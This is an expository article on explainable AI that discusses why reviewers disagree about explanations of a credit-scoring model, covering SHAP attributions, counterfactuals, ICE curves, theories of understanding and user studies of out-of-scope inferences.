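# Why reviewers judge the same explanation of an AI model differently

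## What it means to explain a model and to understand the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It exists because many models, especially deep neural networks, turn an input into an output through so many interdependent numbers that nobody can follow the process by inspection. An explanation is anything people produce to show why such a model gave an output or how it works, such as a chart, a heatmap laid over a medical scan, a sentence or a label. A reader is anyone who interprets an explanation, and a reviewer is a reader who is asked for a verdict on it, such as a rating, a ranking or an approval.

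Reviewers often judge the same explanation differently, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake and sometimes because both have read it correctly but want different things from it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the explanation contains and what counts as understanding it. Researchers have several competing accounts of what counts as understanding.

### A credit applicant with a score of 31

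A single credit decision can introduce the common explanation formats. For a study with lay people, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) adapted a standard dataset on home equity loans. The original task was to predict the risk that an applicant defaults, and the researchers recast it as an application for a higher credit card limit, which their participants would find more familiar. They kept the six of the 23 features that carried the most information about the outcome and trained a three-layer neural network on them, which reached 73% accuracy. The network outputs a score that represents the likelihood of approval. One applicant, whom the researchers call Alex, received a score of 31, and they generated three explanations of that score.

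The first is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. Xuan and colleagues used SHAP, a method that borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average output, and divides the gap between the baseline and the applicant's score among the features:

score = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature 6

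If the baseline were 45 (an invented figure), Alex's six contributions would have to add up to −14. To find one feature's contribution, such as that of the number of loans, SHAP reveals Alex's values one at a time, fills in the values still hidden from other applicants' data, and records how much the expected score changes when the number of loans is revealed. This change depends on which values have already been revealed, so SHAP averages it over all 720 possible orders of the six features. Software usually approximates the average. The reader sees a signed number or a bar for each feature.

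A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For Alex, this means finding the nearest hypothetical applicant whose score would be 50. Xuan and colleagues based their explanations on an algorithm called growing spheres. It samples hypothetical applicants at increasing distances from the real one until it finds one with the desired outcome, then reverses every unnecessary change. The reader sees a short list of features with their old and new values.

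The third format is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. To draw the curve for Alex's rate of on-time payments, a program copies Alex's record many times, writes a different payment rate into each copy, runs the network on all the copies and plots the scores.

All three concern the same applicant and score but answer different questions. Xuan and colleagues asked participants four questions and worked out which format could support an answer to each.

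| Question about Alex | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected the score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of a given feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise or fall if that value went up and the rest stayed the same? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

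An explanation's scope is the set of questions that readers can answer correctly from it alone. No format in the table covers all four questions, and readers often answer the remaining ones anyway. The last "Yes" in the table needs a qualification. Xuan and colleagues let readers add up the effects they read from several ICE curves, but each curve holds the other five features at Alex's present values, so the sum is strictly right only where the features do not interact inside the network.

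### Faithfulness

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Even a clear, well-drawn explanation can be unfaithful. If Alex's chart gave its longest bar to the number of loans while the network ignored that feature, the chart would be unfaithful, and careful reading could not fix it. Faithfulness concerns the model, not the world. A network with 73% accuracy gets roughly one case in four wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong score accurately shows the bad grounds for it.

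Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because for most models nobody has an independent record of the true reasons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of measures. With perturbation measures, researchers remove or alter features in order of their supposed importance. If the attribution picked the right features, the model's predictions should quickly get worse. With localisation measures, researchers build artificial data in which they know where the decisive information is, then compute how much of the explanation falls on that region. Perturbation scores vary with how the researchers alter the features, and localisation measures assume that an accurate model used the intended region, although it may not have. The two families can also disagree about the same explanation. A bank customer or a doctor has neither kind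 of measure available and, as Baer and colleagues point out, cannot verify whether the explanation on the screen is faithful.

### From model to verdict

Baer and colleagues reason that an explanation helps people only if it accurately reflects the model and gives them an accurate understanding of it. A reviewer who has formed a belief about the model from the explanation must then decide whether the explanation is good enough. The verdict therefore depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether the reviewer reads it correctly, and what standard the reviewer applies.

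Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an explanation successful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) sets out the two positions. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation succeeds if it is the correct answer to the question. On a pragmatic theory, it succeeds if it is a good answer for a particular audience, so a correct explanation may still be a bad one. The paper takes the pragmatic side for AI, arguing that the demand for explanations comes largely from users, who gain nothing from an answer they cannot grasp.

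Suppose a bank wants to send Alex the attribution chart, which is faithful to the model, and asks two employees to approve it. The first employee sees a negative bar beside the number of loans and takes it to mean that Alex's current number of loans lowered the score. The second reads the same bar as advice about what Alex should do next, and rejects the chart because the advice looks absurd. They disagree about what the chart means, and the first employee's reading is correct under the definition of SHAP.

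The two reviewers could disagree even if both read the bar correctly. One works in compliance and asks whether the chart identifies the main reasons for the score. It does, so she approves it. Her colleague answers calls from disappointed customers and asks whether Alex could use the chart to get a better score next year. Alex could not, so the colleague rejects it. Further study of SHAP would not resolve their disagreement, because it depends on what the letter is for, which the bank has to decide.

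In both stories, one reviewer approves the explanation and the other rejects it, so the verdicts alone don't show why they disagree. To find out, we have to ask reviewers what they think the explanation means and, separately, what they want it to do. Agreement is just as uninformative, since two people may approve the same chart when only one of them understands it.

### Understanding the explanation and understanding the model

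Everyday speech does not clearly separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model, and for a long time XAI research did not either. Most user studies test whether an explanation improves people's grasp of the model, for instance by having them predict its output for a new case (forward simulation). Xuan and colleagues object that such a test does not establish whether people have understood the explanation itself. To understand an explanation, a reader has to know both what it conveys and where its scope ends.

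A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. Alex may read all six bars correctly, know that they concern only one applicant, and still have no idea what score a neighbour would get. An engineer who has watched the network process thousands of applications may guess the neighbour's score well but misread a chart in an unfamiliar format. The remedies also differ, since Alex needs more information and the engineer needs to know how to read the chart.

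In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez (2020) distinguishes understanding one decision of a model from understanding the model as a system of interdependent parts, and argues that the first requires some of the second. His example is a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about the mechanism. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he does not understand why, because he could not say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Answering these questions requires some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, Páez holds, a person understands a decision only with at least a local grasp of the model behind it.

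By this standard, trying out inputs and watching the outputs gives little understanding of a model. Páez classes it as functional understanding, like knowing that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for seven, without knowing which circuit closes. Someone who settles for this treats the model as an oracle and cannot tell whether patterns that held in past data will hold in future data. This criticism applies directly to ICE curves, which record how the output changes when an input is changed. It seems too severe for Alex, who wants to know whether paying on time would help and can see that on the curve. It matters more for the bank, which will still be using the network after the applicants and the economy have changed.

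### Understanding as a set of abilities

Two reviewers may never agree on whether an explanation produces understanding if understanding is a state inside someone's head. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing understanding by what a person can do. It reviews work in philosophy, psychology, education, causal inference and human factors, finds that each field relies on abilities to analyse or test understanding, and sorts these abilities into six clusters. Its running example is a system that ranks job applicants, including one called April.

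- Recognizing is grasping what a piece of information refers to. The hiring manager sees "10" and knows that it is April's rank. Lay readers may fail even here if the format is an unlabelled heatmap or a correlation matrix.
- Assessing is judging accurately when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or too likely to be so.
- Predicting is anticipating what the system will do with a given input. A careers consultant who knows that April will rank well at a certain company has this ability and may know nothing of the system's interior.
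- Intervening is acting on the system to reach a goal. It runs backwards from a desired outcome to the changes that would produce it, whether April adds something to her application or a developer alters the code.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output or describing how the components interact. It requires putting the knowledge into words, which intervening does not.
- Designing is specifying the components and their organisation so that the whole meets its requirements. Training a deep network does not qualify, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works.

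Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. They treat the order as a tendency. For example, a person may be able to explain how an output came about but not know the field well enough to assess whether it was appropriate. An explanation should support whichever ability its purpose requires, which is not always the one at the top of the pyramid.

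Speith and colleagues answer three objections to their account of understanding in terms of abilities. The first is that abilities may not be necessary, since someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. They concede that their account may not capture the whole concept, but defend it as a tool for research. The second is that abilities may not be sufficient, since a person can parrot an explanation, or guess right when there are only a few possible outputs. They reply that neither counts as really explaining or predicting, and that a careful test will expose both, for example by asking the person to rephrase the explanation or by using a range of altered cases. The third comes from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that researchers should drop the notion of understanding and work directly on aims such as fairness. Speith and colleagues respond that different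 aims often call for the same abilities, and that someone who skips understanding cannot say how an explanation is supposed to serve the aim.

The second objection matters most to anyone who designs a test. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly argues that watching a transparent process and replicating it does not prove that a person understands the underlying phenomenon. Anyone can see an object fall from a table, but how well they understand the event depends on how much physics they know. The paper suggests that a system could question its users to check their understanding at the desired level of detail. Speith and colleagues conclude that self-reports do not count as measures of understanding, because a person's sense of understanding may not match their abilities. Perceived understanding (how well readers say they understand) therefore differs from demonstrated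 understanding (how well they perform on a test).

On this account, two reviewers who disagree about whether an explanation "gives understanding" can both be right if they have different abilities in mind. Speith and colleagues give an example, though they don't present it as a dispute. April, a rejected applicant, needs to assess what led to that one output. Sam, an external auditor, needs to assess the system's statistical properties across many applicants and predict that they will persist. An attribution chart for April's case could help her but be nearly useless to Sam. If both reviewers mean the same ability in the same group of people, they can't both be right, and a test can show which of them is wrong.

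*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, adapts the abilities account of understanding into a working condition. A member of a target group understands something if and only if they have one or more of the relevant abilities. Read literally, this condition is too loose, because merely recognizing something could count as understanding it. The condition becomes useful once somebody specifies which ability is required.

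### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) starts from everyday explanations, in which two parties work towards whatever the listener needs at the moment, and distinguishes two outcomes. Comprehension is "knowing that", or knowledge a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how", or being able to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep, which gives four combinations.

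Buschmeier and colleagues' first example is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall, using a loop that repeats while a counter stays above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the indented lines repeat. Deep comprehension includes seeing that the loop changes the counter that determines whether it continues, and noticing that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness lets the learner make the song start at 77, while deep enabledness lets the learner rearrange the lines and combine several loops to fix the grammar. Buschmeier and colleagues regard comprehension and enabledness as interdependent, since complex actions usually require some comprehension.

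The attribution chart gives Alex a shallow comprehension of the decision by showing that the number of loans lowered the score. The counterfactual explanation gives Alex enabledness by showing which values to change to reach 50. This is also shallow, because Alex can follow the recipe without knowing why it works and wouldn't know what to do instead if one of the changes proved impossible. A reviewer who cares about comprehension will rank the chart first, and one who cares about enabledness will rank the counterfactual first. Both rankings are defensible, and if the only question on a questionnaire is "How well does this help you understand the decision?", each reviewer has to choose what "understand" means.

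The framework's proposers acknowledge a drawback. For convenience, they treat understanding as nearly the same as knowledge, and they grant that knowledge is partly subjective, since two people who read the same book do not know the same things afterwards. This fits everyday teaching well but gives less guidance when a reader comes away confident in a false belief.

### Skills, feelings and purposes

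An older argument about science lies behind these proposals. For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers of science regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation and left it to psychologists. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) restored it as an aim of science in its own right. Its central claim is that the intelligibility of a theory is "essentially contextual", meaning that it depends on circumstances and can change over time. De Regt later developed this view in a book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, which treats the skill of the scientists as the decisive circumstance. Roughly, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see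 at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Someone without that training may not see this, even with the same equations on paper.

On this view, whether an explanation is intelligible depends on who is reading it. An ICE curve can be intelligible to a data scientist and unintelligible to Alex. Two reviewers with different skills can therefore disagree and both be right about people like themselves, though either can go wrong by generalising to everyone. For de Regt, understanding a phenomenon also requires that the explanation meet ordinary scientific demands, such as agreement with the evidence and internal consistency, but it need not be literally true. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) defines understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and accepts idealised and even fictional models as means to it.

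*Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) argues that people accept an explanation when it "feels right", and that this feeling comes largely from two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering higher odds than they had given for events they believed had happened and lower odds for the rest. To study overconfidence, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. Physicists, economists and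 demographers are also overconfident in their own subjects. A false explanation can feel right too, as Galen's presumably did when he traced melancholy to black bile. Trout thinks the feeling does most harm because people treat it as a signal to stop investigating.

The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the experiments concerned forecasts and factual questions. Trout extends the results to explanations on the ground that nothing suggests why-questions are exempt. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* supports this extension, arguing from psychological experiments that scientists too sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. When two reviewers disagree, both can be overconfident, so on Trout's view the sense of having understood is no evidence for either side. If they disagree about what drives the model's output, at most one of them is right. Reviewers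 who agree with complete conviction may also both be wrong.

In *Making sense of understanding*, de Regt (2004) replied to Trout by defending a pragmatic notion of understanding that still matters for knowledge. The two philosophers disagree less than their exchange suggests. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places them at opposite ends of a single spectrum, because both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. They differ over whether understanding is an objective property of the person or varies with context. Trout's evidence counts against relying on feelings of understanding, but not against a theory that requires readers to demonstrate a skill. Speith and colleagues can therefore take a pragmatic view and still exclude self-reports.

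Páez applies the pragmatic view to AI. He argues that an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and that we cannot get a true causal account of a single decision by an opaque network. People can instead use a simplified substitute for the model, such as a decision tree that approximates its behaviour over some range of cases. He compares these substitutes to a subway map, which distorts distances and moves tunnels to be readable but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls this "true enough", and what is true enough for one purpose may not be for another. Readers also differ in expertise. A parole officer or a doctor will not become a computer scientist to use a model, and Páez complains that many researchers build explanations that suit themselves.

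Páez requires a stand-in model to be as faithful to the original as possible, its makers to be open about where it breaks down, and its intended users to be able to follow it. Two reviewers can disagree about a simplified explanation and both be right, just as a transit map can suit someone who needs only the stations but not someone who needs the distances. If they disagree about whether a station is missing, though, one of them is wrong. In the bank's dispute, the compliance officer and her colleague may each have a point about whether Alex's chart suits a letter to customers, because that depends on the chart's purpose, but whether the network used the number of loans does not. Disagreements are harder to settle when a reviewer calls an explanation "true enough" without saying for what purpose, and Páez gives no rule for how much distortion a given purpose allows.

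### Trust and reliance

Many studies ask reviewers about trust instead of understanding, but Baer and colleagues note that a person may trust an AI system more after seeing an explanation without understanding how the system works. Trust usually means the attitude that a model will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is how far the model's output changes what a person decides. A loan officer may distrust a model but follow its scores because there are eighty files on the desk, while another who trusts it may still override it because the bank's rules require a second opinion.

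Some authors tie trust and reliance together. Páez describes trust as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it, and stresses that this decision depends on a person's goals, resources and aversion to risk as well as on the explanation. Two officers with the same chart and the same understanding of it may therefore reasonably act differently. It is still better to measure trust and reliance separately. A questionnaire can record trust, but measuring reliance requires comparing a person's decision with the one they would have made without the model. For example, an officer who was going to refuse Alex anyway agrees with a score of 31 but has not relied on it.

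## What readers infer that the explanation does not say

A loan officer who wants to act on Alex's attribution chart can see from it which features pulled the score down, but not whether Alex should take out another loan, which is outside the chart's scope. Most readers answer such questions anyway by assuming something about how the chart works, for instance that a negative bar marks a value that is too low. Their answer is an out-of-scope inference, a conclusion that the explanation does not support. It can be false even if the chart is faithful and the officer has read every bar correctly.

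### One bar, two opposite conclusions

A small invented model makes the problem concrete. Let the number of loans x add

g(x) = −5(x − 3)²

to an applicant's score, and suppose that loans do not interact with the other five features. The function peaks at three loans and falls away on both sides. If equal numbers of applicants have one, two, three, four and five loans, the average of g is −10. SHAP then has an easy job. Whatever the order in which it reveals an applicant's values, revealing the number of loans moves the expected score from the average to the applicant's own figure, so the attribution is g(x) − (−10).

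| Loans | g(x) | Attribution | Effect of one more loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −10 | +15 |
| 2 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | 0 | +10 | −5 |
| 4 | −5 | +5 | −15 |
| 5 | −20 | −10 | −25 |

Applicants with one loan and with five loans get the same bar, −10, but one more loan would raise the first applicant's score by 15 and lower the second's by 25. A reviewer who takes a negative bar to mean "too few loans" will conclude that the applicant should get more, while a reviewer who takes it to mean "too many" will conclude the opposite. Each will be right about one of the two applicants, but only by luck, because the bar is the same for both. A positive bar is no more reliable. The applicant with three loans has the highest attribution of all, and any change in the number of loans would lower the score.

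Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a similar example with a single input and the function 2 − (x − 1)². A person at x = 1 gets a positive attribution and may think that a higher x would bring a higher score, although the score is already at its maximum. They also point out that the attributions explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output. Alex is more likely to want to know why the score was 31 rather than 50, or what would happen after one more loan. Comparing the output with a desirable outcome instead of the average does not fix this, because SHAP averages over many partial changes to the input, and the effect of the one change Alex could make is only one term in that average.

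Feature attributions raise the same trouble as hand-picked curves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the reader as someone running a statistical test, who must decide from the attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which give a feature that does not interact with others the attribution it would have on its own. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, they prove that no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This result concerns the worst case, so readers might do better with the models banks actually train, but the researchers also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. They recommend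 querying the model directly with changed inputs, which is how a program draws an ICE curve.

Linear models are only a partial exception. If the features of a linear model are independent, each attribution equals the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A negative bar can therefore mean that the feature helps and the applicant has less of it than average, or that it hurts and the applicant has more. To tell which, the reader needs to know whether the applicant is above or below average.

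### Nine readers and three formats

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to see how readers reason when an explanation cannot answer their question. They used social media flyers to recruit adults who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. Participants studied Alex's three explanations one at a time, for two minutes each. They then answered the four questions about Alex using only the explanation in front of them and described how they had reached each answer. Since no format supports all four answers, every participant faced questions that the explanation could not answer.

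The participants generally read the supported information correctly, but they rarely said that anything was missing. The numbers below show how many of the nine drew a conclusion the format does not support.

| Question about Alex | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected the score most? | Supported | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value raise or lower the score? | Supported | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
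| Would the score rise or fall if the value went up? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | Supported | Supported |

Each number reflects a plausible assumption that fails in the loans model. All nine participants judged a feature's importance by the size or shape of its ICE curve. One reasoned that the payment rate must have "affected the current result the most" because its curve was the steepest. In the loans model, every applicant's curve has the same shape, yet the attributions run from −10 to +10. An attribution depends on how the applicant's point on the curve compares with the population average, which the curve does not show. Six participants read a feature's effect from the applicant's position on the curve. An applicant with two loans is below the peak and seems to be losing points, but the attribution is +5 because most applicants are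 no higher on the curve.

Seven participants thought that the features in a counterfactual explanation must be the ones that mattered most for the original score. The algorithm looks for the smallest sufficient change, so a feature that lowered Alex's score by many points can be absent from the list if a small change to it would achieve little. Four participants also thought that if a value has to go up, it must have been lowering the score. The applicant with two loans is again a counterexample, since the number of loans already contributes +5 and a third loan would add 5 more.

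All nine participants also applied the trends in Alex's ICE curves to other applicants, assuming that the model responds to a feature in the same way for everyone. That is true of the loans model, where loans do not interact with any other feature. In a neural network, the effect of another loan may depend on the payment rate or the credit already used, and one applicant's curve cannot show whether it does.

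Nine people are enough to show that this kind of reasoning occurs, but not how common it is. Xuan and colleagues stopped recruiting because later interviews brought no substantially new patterns. A more serious worry is that asking which three features mattered most implies that the explanation contains the answer, and a polite participant will try to give one. But this cannot be the only cause of such reasoning. In the researchers' later online study with 316 people, "cannot tell from this explanation" was a listed answer, and participants who had only the explanation and a short note about it chose it for just 28.7% of the out-of-scope questions about attributions and 16.4% of those about ICE curves.

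The interviews also show that reviewers can agree and still be wrong. All nine participants made the same mistake about whether ICE curves show importance. Only four inferred that an attribution shows what would happen if a value rose, and the other five did not.

### Why a dashboard and a chatbot did not correct the mistakes

If people make mistakes because an answer is missing, supplying the answer should correct them. Xuan and colleagues tested this in the same interviews by showing participants all three explanations on a dashboard, which together support answers to all four questions. Participants went through the questions again and said which explanation they used for each.

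Most participants settled on one explanation they found intuitive and used it for several questions, instead of matching the format to the question. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when they seemed to agree and set them aside when they did not. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, then checked the ranking against the attribution chart. The two appeared to agree, and the participant took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. This mistake is easy to make because a feature with a steep curve will often have a long bar too, but a match for one applicant does not show that the two will agree for the next. Another participant could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution chart, ignored it, and kept using the ICE curves to judge both effects and importance.

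Participants chose one explanation to examine and asked the chatbot questions about it. A language model interpreted each question and picked a suitable explanation method, so participants did not have to choose a format. Ordinary software then ran that method on the credit model to produce a further explanation, so the language model did not make up the numbers. Afterwards the interviewer asked again which of the four questions the chosen explanation could answer.

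Misunderstandings often persisted after this too. One participant, who was examining Alex's attribution chart, received a chart of importance across all applicants and was confused that the rankings differed. The reply did not explain that the first chart was only about Alex. Another participant read about feature attribution but still regarded the features in a counterfactual explanation as the important ones. A third preferred to keep judging importance from ICE curves, because they also show what would happen after a change.

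In each case the participant held one belief about Alex and another about what a kind of chart can show. The chatbot gave better information about Alex but did not address the belief about the chart. A participant who thinks that steep curves mean importance can accept a correct ranking and still misread the next ICE curve. Xuan and colleagues report these two stages through individual cases, without counts or a comparison group. Their evidence shows that extra explanations can fail to correct a misreading, but not how often.

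### An earlier study with 200 people

The interviews followed up on a puzzling result from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who understand an explanation also know what it leaves out. They trained two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, on a public diabetes dataset. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was perfectly faithful to the model and that any misunderstanding came from how readers interpreted it.

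The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each worked with one of the two models and saw four explanations of it in random order:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall;
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes as two features vary;
- a counterfactual explanation in one sentence;
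- the model itself, as an equation with its coefficients or as a tree.

The researchers used a different disease and patient for each explanation to stop participants from carrying knowledge from one to the next. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about information in the explanation, and the other was about information it did not contain, for example that the two features on the decision surface were the most influential of all seven.

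When the explanation contained the information needed to judge a statement, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual explanation and 50% with the model itself. When the information was missing, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual explanation, while random guessing among the three options would give 33%. Participants marked an average of 1.9 of the eight statements as impossible to infer, although this was the right answer for four. Even if every mark had been correct, they would have caught fewer than half of the unsupported statements. Participants who did well on supported statements did no better than others on unsupported ones.

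On statements about information in the explanation, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. But on unsupported statements, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits. This reversal was statistically significant for the importance chart and the model itself, but not for the other two formats. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether an inference goes beyond the explanation.

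Xuan, Small and colleagues conclude from these results that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for over-interpretation in general. There were only four formats, and the pattern depends largely on one of them, the counterfactual explanation, which people found hard to understand and were less likely to over-interpret. The model itself was just as hard to understand, but participants did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy formats. Each format also had its own statements, and some statements may have been trickier than others. A safer conclusion is that clarity does not stop readers from over-interpreting an explanation.

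### Filling in the rest of the story

The experiment counted unsupported conclusions but did not examine how people reached them. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) offer a general account in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, drawing on research into how people explain one another's actions. People understand behaviour as a story in which something in the world leads an actor to see the situation in a certain way, the actor behaves accordingly, and things might have gone differently. They apply this pattern to machines and, as Heider and Simmel found in 1944, even to simple moving shapes.

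The paper's main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it went over a hidden bump and left the road. The sign and the dirt are representation causes, because they affected how the software registered the situation. The reading "50" is the internal representation. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without affecting what the software registered. The fourth element is a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera. When an explanation leaves out one of these elements, the reader will probably guess it.

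Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights the word "Mexican". The highlight identifies the word as a cause, but not which aspect of its meaning mattered or which replacement would have changed the result. One reader may assume that the country matters and that "Indian" would have changed the result. Another may assume that the kind of food matters and that "fish" would have changed it. Both have read the highlight correctly, but they will make different predictions about the next review.

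Other explanation formats leave readers to infer different things. Some methods report a concept that the model has registered in an image, such as whiskers in a picture of a cat. The reader naturally assumes that the model was responding to the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. Other methods show a training image that influenced the decision. If the model has correctly classified a cat as a carnivore, and the influential image shows a tiger, the reader looks for what the two animals have in common. If it has wrongly classified a lion as a non-carnivore, the reader treats the same tiger image as a contrast and looks for what the lion lacks.

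For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds when further cases do not contradict the reader's picture of the model, and it does not have to be faithful. Two reviewers of the restaurant example could therefore both be satisfied until they see a restaurant review that separates "country" from "food". The account is theoretical, and its readers are imaginary. The interviews support its central idea that people fill gaps with assumptions, but the assumptions recorded in them were mostly about how charts work, such as what a steep curve means, and less about how the model represents the world. This may be because numerical charts of credit data prompt people to imagine a mind less often than pictures of animals do.

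In a separate experiment, readers applied explanations of a model's predictions to the world outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people for advice on how a friend, Tom, could increase his salary. The researchers chose nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. A second heard that an AI system used these factors and predicted a low salary for Tom. A third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

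The third group was significantly more willing than the others to recommend acting on the factors, while the first two groups did not differ. Yet the second and third groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they thought the factors were associated with a high salary. So the explanations appear to have changed which factors people saw as causes, not just which they saw as good predictors. People treated a statement about how a prediction would change as advice about how to earn more. Renting a penthouse may be a result of a high salary, so a model can use it to predict salary, but moving into one will not increase Tom's pay.

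### The reader or the omission?

Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite this kind of error leaky. The term adapts an idea from *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on the programming blog Joel on Software. Its main example is TCP, a protocol that lets programs send messages reliably over a network that loses some data and delivers the rest out of order. Programmers can ignore the unreliable network until a cable breaks or a hub gets overloaded. Then they need to know about the layer that TCP was supposed to hide. Likewise, a reader can use an attribution chart for the question it is meant to answer without knowing how SHAP works, but needs to know how SHAP works to tell whether the chart also answers a different question. The same chart can thus be sound for one question and leaky for another, and a limited scope alone does not make it leaky.

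People notice when a software abstraction leaks because the program crashes or slows down. But when a reader uses a chart to answer a question outside its scope, the answer looks no different from a sound one.

Readers are partly at fault, because they distort even what an explanation plainly shows. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that when lay people judged the importance of words from highlighting, their ratings also depended on irrelevant factors such as word length and sentence length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length with a different attribution method and with Wikipedia texts instead of restaurant reviews. The effect appeared even when the importance values were random. Missing information in the displays could not account for these errors. Similarly, many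 of the interview participants kept their first interpretation even though the dashboard contained every answer they needed.

One reason to blame the explanation is that, in the loans model, the charts for the applicant with one loan and the applicant with five have identical bars for loans, so even a careful reader could not get the right advice from the bar. Training does not reliably help either, since data scientists also misread these tools. A chart does not show which questions it can answer, so a reader who has just received three correct answers from it has little reason to distrust the fourth.

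Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort failures into those of the system and those of the user, but argue that the two overlap and can amplify each other. In one of their cases, two similar applicants receive very different explanations. The method may be at fault, or the model may really change its behaviour abruptly between them, in which case faithful explanations should differ. The applicants may also only seem similar to the user. A reviewer unaware of these possibilities may take the difference as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system, while a better-informed reviewer accepts both explanations.

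Out-of-scope inferences have the same mixed origin, but an explanation can omit both the answer to a reader's question and any indication that the answer is missing. Every explanation has to omit many answers, because a chart that covered every possible question would be as unmanageable as the network itself. Jacovi and colleagues want explanations to tell a complete causal story and let readers test their guesses on the model. Xuan and colleagues doubt that making each explanation more complete is the right aim, and would rather help readers notice when they have inferred more than it says. The dashboard supports the second view, at least for charts like Alex's, because it filled in the missing answers but did not mark the limits of what the explanation covered.

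The provider's blame for an omission depends on whether it could have foreseen the question. A rejected applicant will almost certainly want to know what to do next. If the bank sends Alex an attribution chart without mentioning that the chart doesn't show this, the bank bears most of the responsibility for the bad advice Alex reads into it. The bank bears much less if it stated in the letter that the chart applies to one person only and Alex still uses it to guess a neighbour's score. A reviewer who approves the letter has less excuse than Alex, because the reviewer's job includes checking what customers are likely to infer from it.

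## How a reader's training and experience change the verdict

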